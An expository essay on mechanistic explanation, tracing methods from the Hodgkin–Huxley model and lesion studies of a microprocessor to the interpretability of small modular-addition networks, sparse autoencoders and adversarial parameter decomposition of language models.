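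Mechanists and their critics have argued longest about the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve signal. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver calls it an "apparent dream case" of explanation by laws, since one can derive features of the signal from physical laws and background conditions. He nevertheless agrees with what he takes to be Hodgkin and Huxley's own view, that the model was not an explanation. Their equation for the potassium current is

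*I*_K = *g*_K *n*⁴ (*V* − *V*_K),

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *V*_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, and *g*_K is the conductance when every channel is open. The variable *n* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on time and voltage. It is about 0.32 at rest, which makes *n*⁴ about 0.01. If *n* rises to 0.75, *n*⁴ reaches 0.32.

Hodgkin and Huxley made potassium conductance proportional to the fourth power of a variable, *n*, because this fitted their data and was easy to calculate with. They suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles were in position at once, each with probability *n*, but warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this. Biologists later found that the potassium channel does have four subunits, although these change shape instead of moving across the membrane. Levy points out in *What was Hodgkin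 and Huxley's Achievement?* that Hodgkin and Huxley also called simple changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena.

Levy argues that the model left out the molecules because the signal is the combined effect of a nerve cell's many channels, so it depends on how many are open and hardly at all on how each one opens. His argument seems stronger than the opposing one. The potassium and sodium conductances were real properties of the membrane that Hodgkin and Huxley had measured and manipulated separately, and how a single channel opens is a further question.

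Levy and William Bechtel extend the point to organization in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013). They argue that biologists can explain how a mechanism behaves by using graph theory on its pattern of connections and ignoring the specifics of its parts. For example, suppose gene A switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only when both A and B are active. If B builds up slowly, a long burst of A switches on C, but a brief burst ends before there is enough B. Any three genes with this pattern and timing respond the same way. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further and holds that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves details out.

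### What remains in dispute

If a pattern of connections among unspecified parts counts as a mechanism, the three genes have a mechanistic explanation, and the two sides have little left to argue about in the gene example. They still disagree about the finger-wagging model, whose variables don't correspond to any parts, and about whether showing that details are irrelevant is itself an explanation or only a reason to leave them out of one.

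This depends partly on what is being explained. The parts of one fluid can't explain why all fluids share an exponent, and the shared exponent doesn't explain why xenon's critical temperature is 17 °C. But it also depends on a factual question, whether anyone has a reason to think the omitted details don't matter. The renormalization group gives such a reason for fluids, including ones nobody has measured. The main support for the equation for the fingers is that it fits their behaviour, so it is less clear when it would stop working.

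### Laws of training

Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose explaining neural networks by laws that describe how they train. They call the theory "learning mechanics" and want it to predict aggregate properties of training, of a network's internal representations and final weights, and of its performance. It would not track individual weights, much as the gas law does not track individual molecules.

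One of their examples concerns the learning rate *η*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its error is ½*λw*², where *λ* measures how sharply the error curves. Each step then replaces *w* with (1 − *ηλ*)*w*. If *η* is 0.1 and *λ* is 19, this multiplies *w* by −0.9, so *w* changes sign at each step but shrinks towards zero. If *λ* is 21, the multiplier is −1.1 and the swings grow. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at *λ* = 2/*η*, which is 20 here.

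In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that real networks move to this boundary by themselves. When each training step uses the whole dataset, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/*η* and stays close to that value. It stops climbing because, as the swings grow, the error no longer behaves like a simple parabola, and its shape pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

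Another example is the scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. A 2020 study of language models measured an exponent of about 0.076 for size, so ten times as many parameters reduced the measure of error by about 16 per cent. Nobody can reliably predict such exponents from the data and the design of the network. Much like Guggenheim's curve before the 1970s, the scaling laws are a striking regularity without an accepted explanation. Developers still use them to decide how to divide computation between model size and data.

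Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or specially designed networks, and they say extending it to language models will take considerable time. The cases they can solve exactly are much simpler, such as networks that only multiply and add. They also think the theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, a law that exactly predicted an image classifier's error rate would not show that the classifier was recognizing fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

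They look to mechanistic interpretability for answers to such questions, comparing it to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and think a theory could better support its assumptions. One assumption is that features, the properties of an input that a network represents, correspond to directions in its activation space. Another is that circuits, the sets of components said to carry out particular tasks, occupy identifiable places in the network. A theory might show when training produces such features and circuits, although researchers don't yet agree on a formal definition of a feature.

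Interpretability also gives theorists something to explain. Researchers have found attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, and theorists have since built simplified models of how training produces these heads. Interpretability researchers have also found that small networks that learn arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, represent numbers as waves. Theorists are now trying to derive the reason from the training process.

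## Practising on systems small enough to check

Methods of explanation tend to produce an answer whether or not it is right. Lashley drew a conclusion about memory by destroying pieces of cortex, and for decades nobody could check it. Researchers can guard against this by first trying a method on a system they already understand, where they can check the answer. A method that fails there is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. Success is weaker evidence, because the practice system may have been easy in ways that the real one is not.

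### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002), who studied how cells die, imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, and they knew only that it was supposed to play music.

The biologists would buy many working radios of the same kind, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them would find that the music stops when he disconnects a long metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find a graphite object that some radios need instead. After a long controversy, a third researcher would discover a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Readers who know radios will probably recognize the two objects as aerials for different wavebands. The biologists would know what happens when each aerial is missing,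 but not what it does.

With this knowledge they could replace a component that had visibly burnt out, but they couldn't repair a radio whose adjustable components were out of tune, because those components would look the same and have the same connections as in a working radio. An ordinary repairman could. Lazebnik thought this was because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language, which lets them recognize, say, an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device.

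Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retold the story for neuroscientists. In his version, the engineer traces the components, draws the circuit diagram, and then understands the radio well enough to reproduce it. A later study of a computer chip suggests that whether a circuit diagram gives this understanding depends on who is reading it.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

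In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Other researchers had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on this simulation. They could record every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a human brain.

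They also knew what a satisfying explanation would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges numbers with memory. If the instruction is to add, an arithmetic unit adds the numbers, using circuits that add single binary digits. Those circuits consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

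To imitate a brain lesion, Jonas and Kording took each transistor in turn, forced it permanently on, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. With 1,565 of the transistors, all three games did. With 1,560, none did. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the chip has.)

Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use, although the usual reasoning about lesions would treat each one as specific to a game, as a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. Suppose one belongs to a circuit for subtraction, and only Pitfall subtracts anything before its first picture. Damaging that transistor would stop Pitfall alone, even though many other programs would need it too. The 1,565 transistors whose damage seemed harmless are no better understood, since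 some may be vital a minute into the game.

The other methods also gave results that would have seemed reasonable in a paper about brains. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to particular stimuli. But the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

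Jonas and Kording tested statistically whether one region's past activity helps to predict the activity of another. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall. Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are true, but they do little to explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

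A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, and Jonas and Kording list many of the differences. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains evolved, and undamaged regions can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains.

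This reply is convincing about size and noise, but less so about specialization. Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammal's brain is far more specialized than a processor, which sends very different tasks through the same arithmetic circuits. A lesion may reveal more in a brain, as it did in Broca's patient. They also accept that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game. The choice of task therefore caused part of the failure, as it did with Lashley's maze.

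### A network that adds

A small trained network resembles a language model more closely than a chip does, because nobody designed the procedure it follows. There is therefore no designer's diagram to check an explanation against, so researchers have picked tasks simple enough that they can check the network's answer to every possible question.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and roughly 230,000 parameters.

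According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds by turning numbers into angles. For a given frequency *k*, which is a whole number, it places the number *a* on a circle at the angle

*θ* = 360° × *ka* / 113.

If *k* is 14, consecutive numbers are 44.6 degrees apart. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0. The two angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle for 7. Totals above 112 wrap around correctly because 113 steps lead back to the starting point.

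The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*,

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

Both require multiplication. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it takes from a token by a proportion it also computes. In two of the four heads, the information and the proportion were waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly made the waves larger, and the layer of neurons completed the calculation.

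The network then scores every possible answer *c*. At each frequency, the score is the cosine of the angle between the sum and *c*, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. The main network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. In the example, all five cosines are 1 at the answer 7, for a total of 5. At the answer 8 they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.0.

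A single frequency would favour the right answer by very little. With frequency 14 alone, 15 and 112 would each score 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost exactly one turn. But frequency 35 gives both of these answers −0.990. With all five frequencies, the closest wrong answers are 23 and 104, which score about 2.6. (These totals count the five equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others.)

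### Evidence for the five frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's weights and activations. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were appreciably present in the numbers representing the inputs, and the later stages used five of them. The weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the sum accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the combinations of neurons that these weights pick out.

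They then removed each of the five frequencies in turn from the network's final scores, and each removal made its error much larger. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

The network improved when the researchers kept only the parts covered by the explanation, because this removed small irregularities, some perhaps left over from earlier in training, that interfered slightly with the calculation. The explanation is therefore not an exact description of the network, though the difference was tiny. Even before the change, the network typically gave the right answer a probability of more than 0.999999.

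The useful parts of this network are frequencies rather than neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and 44 of these followed frequency 14. Someone who examined one of the 44 by itself would see its output rise and fall with both inputs, but could not tell that it helps with addition. Each of the five frequencies runs through the network from the inputs to the scores, and they hardly interact until the network adds their scores together. The network is therefore nearly decomposable into frequencies. An answer's total score is the sum of five contributions, but the network's choice of answer can't be divided up this way, because each frequency alone leaves several answers almost tied.

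Four other networks, with different random starting weights, also added by turning numbers into angles, but each used three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. A researcher who has explained one network can therefore expect the same procedure in the next, but still has to find that network's frequencies.

The explanation also helped explain a sudden improvement during training. These networks learned their training examples within about 1,400 rounds but did badly on other pairs until about round 10,000, when they suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. They found that it had been building the wave procedure gradually since round 1,400, although this couldn't be seen from its accuracy, and that the sudden improvement came while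 it was losing what remained of its memorized answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used a different procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the Clock and the other the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding the two angles.

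A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 on a clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie between the centre and 2, and the midpoint of the third lies between the centre and 8, so all three are on the line that joins 2 and 8. Pairs that add up to 5 have their midpoints on a slightly different line, and each other sum has its own line too. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

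For points at angles *A* and *B*, the midpoint is

cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2)).

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the line, which depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and its sign shows which side the midpoint is on. To ignore the side, the network needs an absolute value. Two neurons can compute one because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). This procedure therefore doesn't need attention heads to multiply anything.

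The Pizza method has a weakness with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 11 and 5 add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. A Pizza network should therefore do badly on pairs that are nearly opposite, while the distance between the numbers should not affect a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each network. With one circle, the network they identified as a Pizza got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and failed at particular distances between the numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The Clock network got every pair right with three circles.

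With only one circle kept, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the first network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

Both networks had the same task and made no mistakes when intact. Their designs differed mainly in that the Clock network's attention heads could vary how much they drew from each number, while the Pizza network's drew equally from both. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks at many settings between these two, the procedure the networks learned switched fairly sharply from one to the other. Wider networks needed attention that could vary more before they used the Clock.

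Many networks did neither. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that answered every test question correctly arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the procedures these networks used.

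### Whether the procedures are really different

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

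This can't work exactly for 113, which has no smaller factors, but waves can do something similar. In the example of 100 + 20, frequency 14 leaves 7, 15, 112 and a few others as plausible answers, and frequency 35 rules out 15 and 112. McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs few frequencies to do this. By their formula, if a network uses four random frequencies, the right answer modulo 113 will lead every other by a tenth of the maximum score at least half the time. Twelve frequencies would be enough for a modulus of a million. In the networks they trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies also grew about this slowly as the modulus increased.

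Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs in ordinary trained networks. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. If the Clock network worked as Zhong and colleagues thought, these inputs should have traced a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do.

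These groups agree about more than their titles suggest. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks learning this task arranged numbers in circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that waves also appear in a very different kind of network, which generates an image of the answer. The groups disagree about the middle of the calculation, where the network combines the two numbers.

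Nanda and colleagues' evidence is weaker there. They found that formulas containing products of sines and cosines fitted the neurons' outputs well. But McCracken and colleagues believe that a neuron only adds one wave for each number and replaces negative totals with zero. A formula with products would still account for about 98 per cent of the variance in such a neuron's output, so a good fit hardly distinguishes the two accounts. However, a formula in which the distance between the numbers makes no difference accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores of Nanda's network, which is hard to explain if the network is a pure Pizza.

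Nanda and colleagues claimed to have "fully" reverse engineered their network's procedure. Their ablations are strong evidence about which frequencies it uses and how it scores the answers. But they did not settle how the network combines the two numbers, which researchers were still arguing about almost three years later.

### What a large model lacks

Even with one step in dispute, this is among the most satisfying explanations of a neural network. Anyone who can read a clock can understand each of its five parts, and the whole procedure fits on a page. A reader with a calculator can use it to work out which wrong answers the network comes closest to giving, a question nobody had in mind when training it. Frequencies also meet Descartes's demand for parts that are clear by themselves much better than neurons do.

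However, the researchers knew exactly what the task was. Because the right answer depends only on *a* + *b*, they knew to look for waves in *a* + *b* and could recognize them when they appeared. Jonas and Kording made a similar point about their chip, saying that they could have searched for adders if they had known it contained them. Researchers studying a large language model don't have such an exact description of its task, because nobody can write a formula for the right next word in, for example, a letter of condolence.

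The network was also tiny and did only one thing. Anyone can check it for errors by running all 12,769 pairs through it, and some researchers measure understanding by how much shorter a proof of its accuracy can be than this full check. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰ different passages of just ten tokens, far too many to check. Nanda and colleagues add that larger models contain more and larger circuits, and that analysing a single circuit took them a great deal of manual work.

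Finally, the mathematics already existed. For two centuries, mathematicians have used the Fourier transform to describe repeating quantities with waves, and addition modulo 113 repeats. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) observes that this tool is specific to modular addition. McCracken and colleagues recount an attempt to extend the Clock to other operations, including combining two reorderings of a list. Others later reverse engineered networks trained on reorderings and found a different procedure.

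Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime looked unreadable at first. Researchers found nearly every frequency present and concluded that networks multiply in a more complicated way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had put the numbers in the wrong order before looking for waves. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication then becomes addition on a clock with six hours. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remained, and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network was as simple as one that adds, but finding its parts required number theory that researchers happened to know.

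## Choosing the parts of a language model

Researchers needed number theory to find the parts of a network that does multiplication. No comparable theory covers English prose, so language model researchers have tried one kind of part after another, usually moving on when the previous kind failed in some specific way.

### Neurons and attention heads

Neurons were the obvious parts to choose, and some respond to one recognizable thing. But in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many neurons in language models respond to topics with just as little in common. Disabling such a neuron may damage several unrelated abilities, and no short phrase describes what it does.

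Attention heads have the same problem, since one head may do different things in different contexts. Several heads can also share one operation, so silencing any one of them may change very little. A single head can therefore be too large or too small a part to match one operation.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

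Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network must track three features: whether a text is in Korean, whether it is computer code, and whether it is a recipe. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activations, with 120 degrees between any two directions. A later layer measures a feature by how far the activations extend in its direction. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, a feature present at strength 1 lowers the measurements of the other two by 0.5.

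For a Korean text that is neither code nor a recipe, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many neurons replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. For a Korean recipe, the measurements are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the same step leaves the right features but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel, and the network can't distinguish the text from one with none of them.

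This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in one text in 100, two or more occur together in about three texts in 10,000.

It also explains the mixed neurons. If the directions for Korean, code and recipes are at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, the second neuron's activation is 0.5 for both Korean and code, and −1 for recipes. A researcher who recorded only that neuron would conclude that it responds equally to Korean and code. The features are present as directions in the space of both neurons.

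Larger layers have much more room. In a layer with 768 activations, as in the smallest GPT-2, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude, so features stored along them interfere little. Such a layer could hold far more than 768 features if few are present at once. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained small networks to squeeze many rare features through a narrow layer. The networks stored more features than the layer had activations, sometimes arranging them in triangles. Many researchers think language models do the same, but this is still a hypothesis.

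### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find the directions without knowing beforehand what the features are. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Each item is a direction *d*, and the autoencoder approximates the activations **x** by

**x̂** = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*,

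where *b* is a fixed offset and *f* is the strength of each item, which is zero for most items on any one input. Training adjusts the list and the rule for choosing strengths to minimize

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λS*(*f*).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. *S* is a penalty that grows with the number of active items or with their strengths, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. With the three features above, a list of three directions would do well, because most texts would need at most one item.

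In 2023 a group at Anthropic applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and obtained thousands of items. Many of these responded to one recognizable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In 2024 the group extended the method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with lists of up to 34 million items. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Some researchers hoped that a long enough list would contain the model's true features.

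Two observations already counted against this hope. Longer lists often replaced one item with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, an item for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate items for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Longer lists also contained items for particular chemical elements that shorter lists lacked.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether any list could be complete and its items indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with lists of 768 to 98,304 items, and moved items from longer lists into shorter ones. Some added items reduced the reconstruction error, which meant they carried information that the shorter list lacked. Others increased the error because the shorter list already covered the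 same information, which was then counted twice. Of the 1,536 items in one list, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the list of 768.

They also found that some items in longer lists combined several from shorter ones, which the penalty favours. Suppose a network represents colour and shape in perpendicular directions, and the penalty is *λ* times the sum of the strengths. Describing a blue square with one item for "blue" and one for "square", each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2*λ*. A single "blue square" item, halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same activations at a strength of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. With three colours and three shapes, the autoencoder can therefore achieve a lower penalty with nine combined items than with six simple ones, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

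To see how common such combinations were, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the items themselves, using a list of 49,152. It rewrote each item as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. It split an item for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given the entries' descriptions, a language model picked the right item out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The entries accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the items' directions.

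Leask and colleagues conclude that no length of list gives the correct units, and advise researchers to choose a length that suits their task. They studied only two fairly small models and did not test the longest lists, but later evidence tends to support their conclusion. Also in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With lists of about 131,000 items, the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their items.

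A list of simple parts depends on what someone wants it for, which is consistent with Wittgenstein's view. The items can still be useful because a researcher can change an item's strength and see what the model does, as in the bridge example. But the results make it hard to claim that an item is one of the model's own parts merely because it is on the list and has a clear description.

### Features that are not single directions

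A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction. The networks that learned clock arithmetic break this assumption because they place numbers on circles, which need two dimensions. An autoencoder could represent such a circle with a separate item for each number. These items would reconstruct the activations well, but they wouldn't show that 7 comes between 6 and 8, which the network uses to add. In 2024 researchers found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle too.

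In a larger example, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. They found that the model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions of its activation space. Learned items each covered a stretch of this curve, with one responding most to counts in a certain range and the next to slightly higher counts.

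The curve explains more than those items do. Some attention heads rotate it so that the current count lines up with the line width near the end of the line, which produces a strong signal that little room is left. We could describe this using only the items, as many separate interactions between ranges of counts and ranges of widths, but it is much easier to take in as one operation on the curve.

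### Dividing the weights

All these methods divide activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Some researchers have tried to divide the weights instead, since the weights do the computing. They look for parameter components, which are pieces that add up to the network's full weights. Only a few of these components are needed for any one input.

There are infinitely many ways to divide a grid of weights. Suppose a layer turns two numbers into two others, using the weights (3, 1) for the first output and (1, 3) for the second. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and the input (1, −1) gives (2, −2). If we divide the grid by rows, both inputs need both pieces. But we can also write the grid as the sum of a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first piece produces the whole output for (1, 1), and the second produces it for (1, −1). If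 the layer only receives those two inputs, the second division describes its behaviour more simply, though every weight is split between the two pieces.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for such a division automatically. Like the two pieces above, each piece measures how far the activations extend in one direction and outputs that amount in another. They call these pieces subcomponents because several can be grouped into a larger component, though they seldom needed to group them.

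They train the pieces to meet four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should matter for any given input. Removing the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged. Each piece should also be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as one piece. To encourage simplicity, they penalize a piece that matters on many inputs more heavily than a pair of pieces that each matter on half as many.

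### Why the ablations are adversarial

The third requirement prevents a method from cheating with a lookup table. If the output only had to stay the same when all the irrelevant pieces were removed, a method could invent one piece for every text in the training data, built to give the right output on that text, plus a last piece that makes the total come out right. These pieces would pass the test every time without explaining how the network works. They fail when some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces have to stay in, because those pieces disturb the output.

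Nobody can test every combination of ablations, and random ones miss the worst cases. Suppose 100 supposedly irrelevant pieces affect an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1, so they cancel. If we toss a coin to decide whether to remove each piece, the output typically changes by about 0.5. If we remove exactly the 50 negative ones, it changes by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging ablations throughout training and adjust the pieces to withstand them. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

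The number of parts selected to explain a prediction can depend on whether the selection considers adversarial ablations. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Selecting the fewest parts that could produce this prediction, without considering adversarial ablations, left six. Some of these carried information about the princess's gender, and others responded to the verb. With those six alone, the probability rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when a search could choose which of the other parts to remove. A selection that took such ablations into account kept 150 parts, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

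The six pieces make a much more satisfying explanation than the 150, but they don't faithfully describe what the model does. They can produce the word "her", while the complete model also has to suppress pieces that would predict something else.

The test can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive features each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and a search could remove only the pieces whose noise points one way. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this when they evaluate a decomposition by making the search use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know exactly how much resistance to the search they should require.

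### Results on a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as the smallest GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues split all its weights into pieces, except those that convert tokens to numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training left only about 10,000 in use, and on average 205 of these mattered at each token.

When the researchers made between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, used nearly all their pieces regardless of how many they had. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, although a stable number of pieces doesn't by itself show that the pieces are the same each time. The method's pieces were about as easy to interpret as those from ordinary transcoders.

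Adding all the pieces back together nearly reproduced the original model. A version using only the pieces that supposedly mattered was less accurate, predicting text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. OpenAI researchers had earlier reported a figure of 10 per cent when they replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million items. The new method did about as well while replacing almost the whole model, though the models are too different for a close comparison.

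The pieces withstood a short adversarial search but failed under a longer one. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had moved from the original ones by 0.83 on a standard measure, where zero means no change. After 320 steps they had moved by 40, whereas giving every token the same probability would score only about 8. The supposedly irrelevant pieces can therefore still badly distort the model's predictions in the wrong combination.

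Many language models have an attention head that draws mainly on the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the part responsible for attending to that token. In one layer of this model, such a head put about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attended to it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to two pieces that interact across several heads. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them, while removing other pieces of the same kind had no visible effect. The behaviour therefore has identifiable parts, but each part is spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time would have split it up.

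Another pair of pieces detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". One responds to "it" and the other to linking verbs, and the model attends from the verb to the pronoun when both are present. It often does this even when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence, a mistake that a neater explanation would have left out.

### Editing the model by hand

If the pieces are really the model's parts, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed its output direction to strongly favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and its other predictions changed much less.

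The researchers compared the hand edit with the usual method, which trains a small addition to the weights on examples of the desired behaviour. Trained on ten examples, the addition disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that they understood this piece well enough to reuse it, but not that most pieces would be as easy to change.

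They list other limits. Some pieces still do two unrelated jobs. The measure of simplicity they use is a stand-in for one that nobody has worked out. Most importantly, they can trace which pieces influence which others on a given text, but they haven't explained how the pieces combine in the neurons, where the effects don't simply add up.

### The assumption of modularity

Bushnaq and colleagues begin by assuming that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Without this kind of modularity, they write, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units." They are right to state the assumption openly, because their method will divide any network into parts, whether or not the network is modular.

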